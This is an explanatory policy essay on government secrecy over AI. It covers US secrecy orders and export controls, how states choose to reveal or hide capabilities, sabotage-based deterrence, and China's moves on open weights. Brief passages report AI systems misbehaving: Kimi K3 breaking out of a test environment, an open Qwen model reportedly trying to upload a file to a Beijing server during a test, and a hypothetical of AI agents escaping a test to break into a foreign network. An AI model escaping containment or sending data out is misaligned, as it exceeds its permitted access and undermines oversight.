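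The free-speech argument is strongest for AI papers and training code, which researchers write for one another, and weaker for model weights. The Bernstein panel stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody can read billions of numbers that way. A court might therefore treat publishing weights as supplying a machine rather than as speech. The government would then have the most freedom to restrict open weights and the least to restrict a paper explaining how to train a model, even though the paper might help a well-funded rival more.

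### Information that is secret from birth

Nuclear information is subject to a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy. The data stay in the category until the government removes them, even if no official has classified them and their author has never worked for the government. People therefore call such information "born secret".

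In 1969 Keeve Siegel's private company, KMS Industries, began developing ideas for producing energy by compressing small fuel pellets with lasers. Because these ideas overlapped with the physics of hydrogen bombs, the US Atomic Energy Commission claimed them as restricted data and blocked the work.

In 1971 the commission signed a contract that let KMS continue its research at its own expense under government secrecy rules. In May 1974 the company detected neutrons from a laser-compressed pellet, a result the government's much larger laboratories had not yet announced. KMS later depended heavily on federal contracts. The company still made progress under the rule, but the rule made its right to do research depend on an agency that funded competing laboratories.

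The best-known test of the rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, an activist, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used only unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case continued. He accepted that the article did not give complete instructions, but thought it could help another country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He considered wrongly allowing publication far more dangerous than wrongly blocking it.

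In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher with much the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

Warren's reasoning could apply to AI with little change, since an official could argue that a training method would help a hostile state reach a dangerous capability sooner. Proving the harm would be difficult, because experts still disagree about the dangers of the next AI model, whereas everyone involved in the *Progressive* case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

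In a third case, the Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, in Sydney. Enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. American officials had long left private research on new enrichment methods unclassified until a method showed a reasonable chance of separating useful quantities. In June 2001 the Department of Energy decided that parts of SILEX were restricted data. By then Silex Systems had an American partner, and the two governments had signed an agreement to protect the technology.

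Silex Systems stayed in business despite the secrecy. General Electric bought rights to the process in 2006, and American regulators licensed a commercial plant in 2012, though the company never built it. Secrecy hurt Silex less than it had hurt Nicolai's plans because the buyers were a few large companies that could work under security rules.

The SILEX approach is the most plausible model for AI secrecy. Under it, a government could leave research open until a system passed a threshold, such as the ability to design a biological weapon or automate most AI research. This would be narrower than classifying all AI research from the start, which would cover university courses and shopping websites. But like other capability thresholds, it would give developers an incentive to test weakly or report late.

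### Which powers reach an AI developer now

The Invention Secrecy Act is poorly suited to frontier AI because its secrecy orders apply only to inventions disclosed in patent applications. Instead of patenting their training methods, developers mostly treat them as trade secrets, which the law protects only while the owner keeps them secret. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's training methods without a government order.

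The House committee's report cites a Navy lawyer who testified in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's special hull paint without much fear of quick copying. A patent application for the paint, however, disclosed "the complete story". A hosted AI model is like the barrel of paint, though distillation makes it easier to copy. A developer ordered to keep its method secret would therefore be doing what it already does, but it would lose sales and publicity if it had to hide the capability.

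Other powers could do more, as the table shows.

| Power | When it applies | Main limit for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | Someone applies for a patent | Developers can choose not to apply |
| Restricted data | Information concerns nuclear weapons or material | Most AI research has no nuclear content |
| Ordinary classification | The government owns, produces or controls the information | It does not reach purely private research |
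| Export controls | Technology goes abroad or to a foreign national | The rules mostly exempt published information |
| Government contracts | A company accepts secrecy terms | The company can refuse the contract |

The restricted data rule already affects a small part of AI work. A nuclear bomb design would be restricted data even if a language model produced it from public sources. Anthropic has relied on the US government's National Nuclear Security Administration to test what information Claude can give about nuclear weapons.

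Export controls are the strongest power in practice, as shown when the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models. They also apply to foreign employees, so they resemble a secrecy order inside the company. Full restricted data rules would be stricter, because access normally requires a security clearance and American citizenship. If frontier companies employ as many foreign researchers as Dean Ball thinks, a developer could lose many of the people who understand the technology.

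The Biden administration came closest to a standing secrecy rule for AI in January 2025, when it announced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted open weights, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing its model. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule. Also in January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban AI exports to China and joint research with Chinese institutions. Neither measure would have classified AI research inside the United States.

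The government would find it hard to impose secrecy on a model already in wide use. Millions of people know what the leading chatbots can do, whereas Nicolai's scrambler had not reached the shops. The government could more easily restrict a model that a developer still uses only internally, when few outsiders would notice. It could do so even if the developer were listed on the stock market, because securities rules let companies leave classified information out of their public filings. If it restricted such a model at Anthropic, investors might learn less about the company's most important system than they do today.

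### Why the courts have settled so little

The Supreme Court held in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case that the government needs a very strong reason to stop publication in advance. Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors may fail that test. But the House committee found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified, and the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no First Amendment challenge to one.

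The following year, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple, sued over orders on their system for protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before a judge could decide the constitutional question. It had also backed down in its disputes with Davida, Nicolai, *The Progressive* and Bernstein. Nestor points out that an inventor may lose the right to sue once an order ends, and proposes that Congress preserve that right.

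An AI company fighting a secrecy order would therefore have little precedent to rely on. It might also be less willing to fight than a professor or a magazine, because it would still need the government's permits, contracts and goodwill. Researchers who wanted to publish might resist more strongly than their employer.

### What inventors did in response

The clearest evidence that secrecy orders change how companies behave comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep thousands of patent applications secret. The economist Daniel Gross found that firms that received these orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. They may have stopped inventing in those fields or kept their inventions to themselves. AI developers could easily keep inventions to themselves because they already file few patents on their most valuable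 methods.

An inventor can defeat a secrecy order by publishing before applying for a patent, since the Patent Office may point out to an agency that the secret is already public. American law generally gives inventors a year after publishing to apply, and Nestor argues that changes in 2013 widened this loophole. Most other countries, however, refuse patents on inventions already published. The inventors of RSA, a widely used encryption method, described it publicly in 1977 before applying for a patent, and as a result they received an American patent but no foreign ones. This does not show that they published first to avoid a secrecy order, but MIT, where they worked, routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and to outside experts at the same time.

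Moving abroad is harder because the research itself has to move. An inventor who makes something in the United States needs a licence to seek a foreign patent within six months of applying at home. Some research did move under the export rules of the 1990s. In 1999 the American company RSA Data Security opened an Australian business where local programmers could write strong encryption software for customers worldwide. American secrecy rules can still apply to technology developed abroad, as they did to SILEX, an Australian technology, once its owner wanted American partners.

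Secrecy can also slow other people's work. Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri found that later patents cited inventions 45% less often if those inventions had spent five years under secrecy orders, and that the gap remained after the orders ended. Inventions may also be too old to sell by the time they are released. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether any invention released that year had since received a patent, the Patent Office had no record of one.

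Government contractors have the least reason to object to a secrecy order. The House committee noted that a contractor under an order can often keep selling to the government, and sometimes abroad, while a company without government contracts may lose its whole market. KMS came to rely on federal money, and most companies under orders today already have government ties. A frontier developer that earned most of its revenue from the armed forces could probably accept secrecy too. One that sells to millions of ordinary customers would lose far more, and would have good reason to keep officials from learning about a model until it was ready to sell.

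## When do states reveal an AI capability and when do they hide it?

A weapon deters only enemies who know about it, but those enemies can also start preparing a defence. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system meant to launch its nuclear missiles even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Mahnken (2020) notes in *Selective Disclosure* that Moscow kept the system secret for some time, during which it could not deter an attack. Governments that build or control powerful AI systems face the same dilemma. They must also consider that a frightened rival may respond with force, which companies seldom have to fear from competitors.

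### Why states misrepresent their strength

War is destructive, so two states should both prefer a settlement that reflects who would probably win. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fail to find one. Each state knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and has reasons to mislead. It may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, as the Soviet air force did in 1955 when it made a few new bombers look like many as they flew over a parade. Or it may hide its strength because an enemy who knew of it would prepare.

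Announcing the truth doesn't solve the problem, because a weak state could make the same announcement, and in Fearon's model the listener makes the same demand whatever it hears. Costly actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing, but some of them increase the risk of war. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Describing the plan to correct the Russians' estimate would probably have helped them prepare for the attack.

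An example with invented numbers shows when revealing a capability is worthwhile. Two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. If each has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 35 from a war, so both prefer to divide the territory evenly. One of them then secretly acquires an AI system that raises its chance to 90%. It now expects 75 from a war, but its rival doesn't know about the system, still expects 35, and will give up no more than 65, so they fight.

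If the stronger state reveals the system, its rival can take countermeasures. Suppose these reduce the stronger state's chance of winning to 80%. If the two sides share equally what they save by not fighting, the stronger state gets a settlement worth 80, so it does better to reveal. If the countermeasures reduce its chance to 60%, the settlement is worth only 60, and it does better to stay silent and fight. Revealing is the better choice only if its chance of winning stays above 75%.

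A strong state may try to look weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) opens with an example from the Korean War. In autumn 1950 China wanted to stop American-led forces from taking North Korea, yet it moved more than 300,000 soldiers there in secret. They hid by day and had orders to stand motionless if an aircraft appeared. American commanders thought they faced at most 70,000 Chinese troops and launched an offensive on 24 November. A Chinese counterattack defeated it. China might have deterred the advance by showing its army, but that would have exposed the army to American bombing.

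In Slantchev's model, one state makes a demand, and an opponent that refuses must decide whether to buy extra forces before the fighting starts. Suppose those forces would cut a strong state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points but a weak state's by only 5, and the opponent considers them worth buying only if it expects a cut of more than 15 points. It will then buy them only if it thinks the chance that it faces a strong state is above 40%. A strong state may therefore make the same modest demand a weak state would. It gets a worse deal if the opponent accepts, but fights an unprepared enemy if the opponent refuses. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of weakness when a state faces an enemy than when a company faces investors.

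### When revealing a secret weapon pays

A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but some capabilities depend on a weakness that the enemy can repair, such as a flaw in its missile-control software. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. The enemy may not believe a state that only claims to have one, but a demonstration may lead the enemy to repair the weakness.

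Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that this changes in a long peacetime rivalry, when political gains matter more. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could potentially duplicate it, so losing it would matter less, and when the rival may be unable to counter it effectively.

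American submarine tracking in the 1960s met neither condition well. The United States was very good at following Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. They did so after a spy ring told Moscow, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the tracking ability they had lost. By 1986 the US Navy had published a strategy of hunting those submarines early in a war. Moscow already knew much of the secret by then, so admitting it did less harm.

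In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet military conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Green and Long suggest that this was an easy choice because the interception method was not unique and the Soviet air defence forces would probably resist expensive changes to their communications.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that states have more than two options, since they can reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. He also doubts that total secrecy always helps in war, because soldiers who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. The same could happen with an AI system that only a few officials had been allowed to try.

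### The stealth announcement of 1980

On 22 August 1980 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, announced that American engineers could build aircraft that existing air defences could not intercept. Journalists had just reported the programme, and Brown argued that he could no longer credibly deny it. According to the transcript in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980), William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, then listed what would stay secret: the techniques, how well each worked, the features of particular aircraft, and their budgets and schedules. Brown also refused to name the contractors, so that spies would not know where to look.

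The government protected most of those details for years. Mahnken recounts that the F-117, the first stealth fighter, flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. That year the CIA reported that knowing about stealth might have helped the Soviets focus their research, but it had no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure. Green and Long think American agents also fed Moscow misleading details. The disclosure may have strengthened deterrence, but nobody can show that the Soviets would have behaved differently without it.

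Stealth met Green and Long's second condition well because the Soviet Union could not quickly replace its huge radar-based air defence network. American intelligence estimated in 1985 that the network would remain vulnerable for at least another decade. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviets nevertheless increased air defence spending by 8% a year, which some American strategists welcomed because it left less money for offensive weapons.

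Brown's announcement also had an obvious use in domestic politics. President Carter faced an election in November, and his opponent, Ronald Reagan, had attacked him for cancelling the B-1 bomber. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure*, a House subcommittee later concluded that Brown was trying to make the administration look good, and argued that official confirmation helped the Soviets far more than press rumours did. A retired admiral testified that Carter had authorised the leaks to create a pretext for the announcement. Carter denied this, and the subcommittee could not establish who was right. The announcement could have served both deterrence and Carter's campaign, so its political value doesn't prove that deterrence was an excuse.

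### Three kinds of AI capability

An unpatched software flaw is a clear example of a clandestine capability. If a government could use one to switch off a rival's power grid, it would lose that ability once it revealed the flaw and the rival repaired it. The loss is not always immediate. In March 2017, Microsoft released a repair for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had secretly exploited for years. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to spread through computers whose owners had not installed the repair.

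A strong AI model could make governments more willing to reveal individual flaws in a rival's systems, because a government that can find replacements quickly can give up one flaw to prove that it could find others. But a rival with a similar model can find and repair flaws in its own systems faster, so the remaining flaws may not stay useful for long.

A general lead in AI models is more like stealth technology, in that a rival that learns of it still needs chips, researchers and time to catch up, although distillation may let it copy part of the leader's work. Foreign governments can also see much of the lead already by testing commercial models. A state therefore loses little by revealing that its models are better, provided it hides its training methods and military uses.

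Foreign governments may still misjudge the size of a lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two states could each enter a crisis believing they were ahead. Commercial models may also be a poor guide to the systems governments keep private. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June 2026 that China might well have very good unreleased systems, but he was speculating.

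A project close to achieving a decisive advantage is the most dangerous thing to reveal. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could disable an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, but a state that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might still attack first.

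Honest disclosure might not calm the rival. Fearon's other explanation for war is that states cannot always make believable promises, and a state about to become dominant can hardly guarantee that it won't exploit its position later. Proof that its AI project was about to succeed would make that promise more important but no easier to believe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the difficulty of making believable promises contributes more than secrecy does to the risk of a pre-emptive war over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

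| Capability | Could the holder replace it? | Could a rival respond in time? | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched flaw | Perhaps, with a model that finds more | Yes, often cheaply | Hide it |
| General lead in models | Yes, with newer models | Only slowly | Reveal the lead, hide the methods |
| Project near a decisive advantage | Probably not | Yes, by sabotaging it before completion | Hide it, unless disclosure is part of a deal |

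### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The threat is meant to deter any state from seeking lasting dominance through AI. If one tried, its rivals would disrupt the project, perhaps starting with spying, moving on to covert cyberattacks on its model training, and bombing its data centres as a last resort.

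Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the great powers are already close to this position, because large AI projects are easy to attack and hard to defend. They want governments to make the threats clearer and less likely to start a wider war, partly by building data centres away from cities and agreeing on ways to inspect them.

The scheme needs rivals to see one another's progress. They must detect a bid for dominance while they can still stop it, and they must recognise when a state is holding back, because otherwise that state gains nothing from its restraint. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and a rival's spies correctly identify 80% of such bids but also mistake 10% of ordinary projects for them. The spies would raise correct alarms about 4% of all projects and false alarms about 9.5%, so only about 30% of their alarms would be genuine. A state that sabotaged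 a project after every alarm would usually attack an ordinary one.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in 2025 that governments would struggle to see enough of a rival's work or to be confident that sabotage would succeed. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Even a developer may misjudge its own progress, as Anthropic did when it was slow to notice its research had sped up.

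It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI may take over research gradually. American companies already use their models to build better ones, so a nervous rival could claim that this justified an attack, while the companies could reply that people still directed the work. An attack reserved for an obvious bid for dominance may come too late, but an earlier one may punish ordinary research.

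Sabotage might also only delay a state's progress, because the state can rebuild a data centre and keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would risk war, so the country's leaders might not believe a threat to do it. If they did believe it, they would have good reason to bury their computers, spread them across many sites and tighten secrecy, which would make their progress harder to see.

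Supporters of the scheme can reply that a rival needs only enough information to become suspicious, and that projects with thousands of employees and enormous electricity bills are hard to hide. This reply is reasonable for a huge new training run but much weaker for a software improvement at an existing data centre, which could produce a large advance with little visible change.

### What players did in simulated races

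Since real evidence is scarce, researchers have used games to explore how states might behave. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants played governments and technology companies competing to develop AI that could transform society.

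Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was one of the most common events, and players used cyberattacks widely, especially for spying. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. When players agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

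The last result supports the fear that a state might hide a project close to success. But the findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who did not report how often each event occurred. Players also knew they were in a game about an AI race, and risked nothing by starting a war. The study is better evidence that people in such a situation readily think of these strategies than that real leaders would choose them.

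### Who are governments talking to?

In their June 2026 warning, the Five Eyes intelligence agencies told company boards and executives to make sure their companies' security would hold up in a real incident and urged them to use AI for defence, so the main audience was domestic. The warning gave foreign spies little they could use, because it was too general to reveal which systems the agencies had tested or what the agencies' own tools could do.

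Officials told Axios that the rapid progress of Chinese and Japanese models was partly behind the alarm. Yet President Trump told the same outlet that "we're beating China by a lot". The two messages make more sense as advice and reassurance for people at home than as a single signal to Beijing. The warning encouraged businesses to spend on security, and Trump's boast gave voters reason to think his policies were working.

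Trump made a similar claim in September, when he said a smart president was all the country needed to keep AI under control. "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," he said (Rendall et al.). Chinese officials could learn little from this, since they can compare the two countries' public models and know that an American president would claim to be ahead whether or not it was true. Most voters cannot compare the models so easily.

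A signal meant to convince a rival should include something the rival can check. For example, a government could copy OpenAI's use of mathematical proofs but let the rival's mathematicians choose the problem. Because this would impress voters less than a claim to be winning, it would suggest that the message was meant for the rival.

Agencies also have domestic reasons to advertise. Mahnken notes that officials who develop weapons like to show them off to secure funding, while security officials want to hide them and commanders want both secrecy and enough openness to train their troops. A disclosure may therefore reflect a dispute over budgets more than a plan to influence an enemy.

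Private talks are better suited to messages for a rival because neither government has to impress its voters. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue about advanced AI, Reuters reported. American officials called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

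The incident channel could be useful even if neither side can verify everything the other says. If an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack, and both governments would want to prevent that. Fearon acknowledges that talk can affect bargaining in some settings, and this shared interest makes it more believable. But a government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so a government reporting an accident would need to provide logs or other evidence, which might reveal how its systems worked.

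The channel concerns accidents, so neither country could learn from it alone how strong the other's best systems are. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They may be right, but American commanders also looked for visible preparations in 1950 and drew the wrong conclusion when they found few. Large purchases of chips and electricity would be better evidence than official statements, because a state needs both chips and electricity to build many powerful systems.

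## Why do Chinese developers publish, and what pushes them towards secrecy?

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, several Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. More began doing so after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on its training. In 2026 the Chinese government moved to tighten control over AI exports. That November the e-commerce company Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, although Qwen is the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

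### What a developer gains by giving its weights away

When Chinese developers publish their models, a foreign company that does not want to send its documents to a server in China can download a model and keep the documents on its own computers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits this openness with winning Chinese developers trust, users and brand recognition around the world, at the cost of revenue.

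Outsiders can also investigate a model they have downloaded. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Canadian developer Cohere said one of Alibaba's smaller open models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so it stood to gain from that finding, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

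DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave other reasons in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication 36Kr. He argued that closed models bring only a temporary advantage, since OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up, and that DeepSeek's lasting strength was what its team had learned. The company therefore lost little by publishing. Publishing also helped with recruitment, because engineers are proud when others build on their work. Liang said DeepSeek would stay open. That was easy to promise while the company was well behind the leaders, but it has since published much stronger models.

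Other programmers may improve an open model for free by finding faults, writing software that runs it faster or adapting it to new languages. When DeepSeek released the code of several internal tools in February 2025, it said "every line shared becomes collective momentum". People who build tools around a model also have a reason to choose its successor, so a popular family of models can become a standard without official approval.

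Open weights also let a developer reach customers it could not serve on its own hardware. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, and a foreign business that runs a model itself uses none of the developer's chips.

Free models also limit what competitors can charge. Any hosting company can offer the same weights, so hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of running the model. In June Axios noted that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one leaderboard at about a fifth of the running cost. The pressure on prices also hurts other Chinese developers. Alibaba can bear it better than a start-up because it also sells the computing power that customers use to run open models.

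A start-up can publish a model's weights and still try to earn money from them, as Moonshot does with the licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its latest flagship. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains that anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with over 100 million monthly users must display the model's name, which gives Moonshot free advertising.

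### State secrets and travel

China's State Secrets Law already covered secrets in science and technology, and people whose jobs give them access to state secrets need permission to go abroad. In February 2024 the legislature added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if they leaked. The category covers what government bodies and similar organisations produce or obtain in their official work, so it would not normally apply to a commercial chatbot. It could apply to a ministry's tests of a model, and perhaps to a developer's work for that ministry. Because "adverse effect" is vague, a cautious company may withhold more than the law requires.

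In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information then reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are right, DeepSeek was publishing its weights while restricting travel by the people who had made them. These policies are compatible because engineers know much that the weights do not reveal.

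### Manus, Moonshot and foreign money

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion purchase. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a July 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that officials investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law. In June 2026 the government issued wider rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology and data.

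An opinion column in Business Standard says that officials also ordered Moonshot to get approval before accepting foreign venture capital. It does not say whether Moonshot has sought or received approval.

These measures keep companies, staff and unpublished know-how under Chinese control, but none of them stops a developer from publishing a model. They could make publishing more or less likely. A start-up that cannot sell itself to Meta can still win foreign users by publishing its weights. But if it also loses foreign investors, it may need to charge for a model it would otherwise have published.

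### The summer meetings and the October draft

Reuters also reported that the Ministry of Commerce had spent about a month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Three people familiar with the talks said that Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, TikTok's developer, had taken part. The officials considered restricting open and closed models, including unreleased ones. They also discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and limiting who could fund AI start-ups. Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China.

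At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had already suggested how such limits might work. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to notify the government, while more advanced technology would need a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models within China or withhold them from the public altogether. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which gives the proposal some standing but does not make it policy.

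The ministry published a milder proposal on 16 October, a draft revision of China's long-standing catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The government added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft would add 23 AI technologies. Six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

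The proposed bans are fairly narrow. They cover AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, for example, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The licence requirements would reach ordinary frontier models. They would apply to the weights, source code and training techniques of any model that meets one of three tests:

- at least 10^26 computing operations in training;
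- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, found that no released Chinese model had met the first test by 20 October, while four had met the second.

How strictly the government would treat a model above these thresholds depends on how foreigners get access to it. The table is based on the ministry's answers, which IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces.

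| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a hosted service | No export control |
| From weights already public | No export control |
| From newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| From the developer's own servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

A developer could therefore publish its weights worldwide more easily than it could give them to one foreign customer. This rule makes more sense if the government wants the influence that open models bring and a say over private deals than if it mainly wants to keep Chinese models out of foreign hands. A developer would still have to apply for an automatic licence, so officials would learn of a release in advance and could later tighten the conditions.

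The draft may also encourage developers to understate what they have. ChinaTalk notes that a company could design a model just below 2 trillion parameters. A company that wants to license its weights abroad might also avoid public rankings, since a top-ten place on a single measure could bring the model under control.

Only one part of the announcement is in force so far. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk notes that they must give the technology's secrecy grade on the form, and details of exports made without a contract, which may mean publishing weights. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state media said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing.

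The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the measures as a proposal on 3 December. Another law firm's review, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), says it is unclear even which activities companies must register now. The announcement deals with exports, so it does not settle the ideas from the summer about funding or theft. It does require registration when a Chinese technology owner comes under foreign control, which ChinaTalk believes writes the Manus decision into the rules.

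### Which leading models are still open?

Most of the leading Chinese models released in 2026 have open weights, including one that Moonshot published while the consultation was under way.

| Model | Weights | What its developer has revealed about the method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (April) | Open | Architecture and much of the training method |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July) | Open | At least the size and architecture |
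| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, August) | Open | At least the size and architecture |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, October) | Open since November | Size, architecture and the effect of removing cyber data |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba, November) | Closed | Size and an outline of the architecture |

Even the open developers keep their training data and much of their code private, but their papers can be far more informative than OpenAI's report on GPT-4. DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on its V3 model described the architecture in detail and gave the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time (about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips). Alibaba had promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models with open weights, but it had published no technical report on Qwen4-Max when TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reviewed that model.

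Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, as it did in 2025 with Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max. Closing the new model is therefore at most a return to an older practice, although Stan contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships, which she describes as open. ByteDance has also long kept its main Doubao models closed. The October draft did not force Alibaba to withhold the weights, since publishing them would qualify for an automatic licence.

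Chinese developers have changed their practice more clearly in cybersecurity. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of recent models. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights.

The draft may not be the main cause. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro only a week after the ministry published the draft, and Constantin notes that the company had already removed hacking data by then (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Moonshot probably decided to do this before the draft came out, though it may have known what was coming, since the ministry said it had consulted major companies. Moonshot also had safety reasons. Its previous model, Kimi K3, had broken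 out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and in October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

### Will the openness last?

One view is that Chinese developers publish because they are behind, and will stop as they approach the frontier. A follower loses less than a leader by disclosing its work, and needs the publicity more. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* put the gap with American models at about seven months in July. It also quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, who expects that China will have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, argues that the October list mostly covers fields in which China has moved from following to leading,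 and that China wants to protect its gains.

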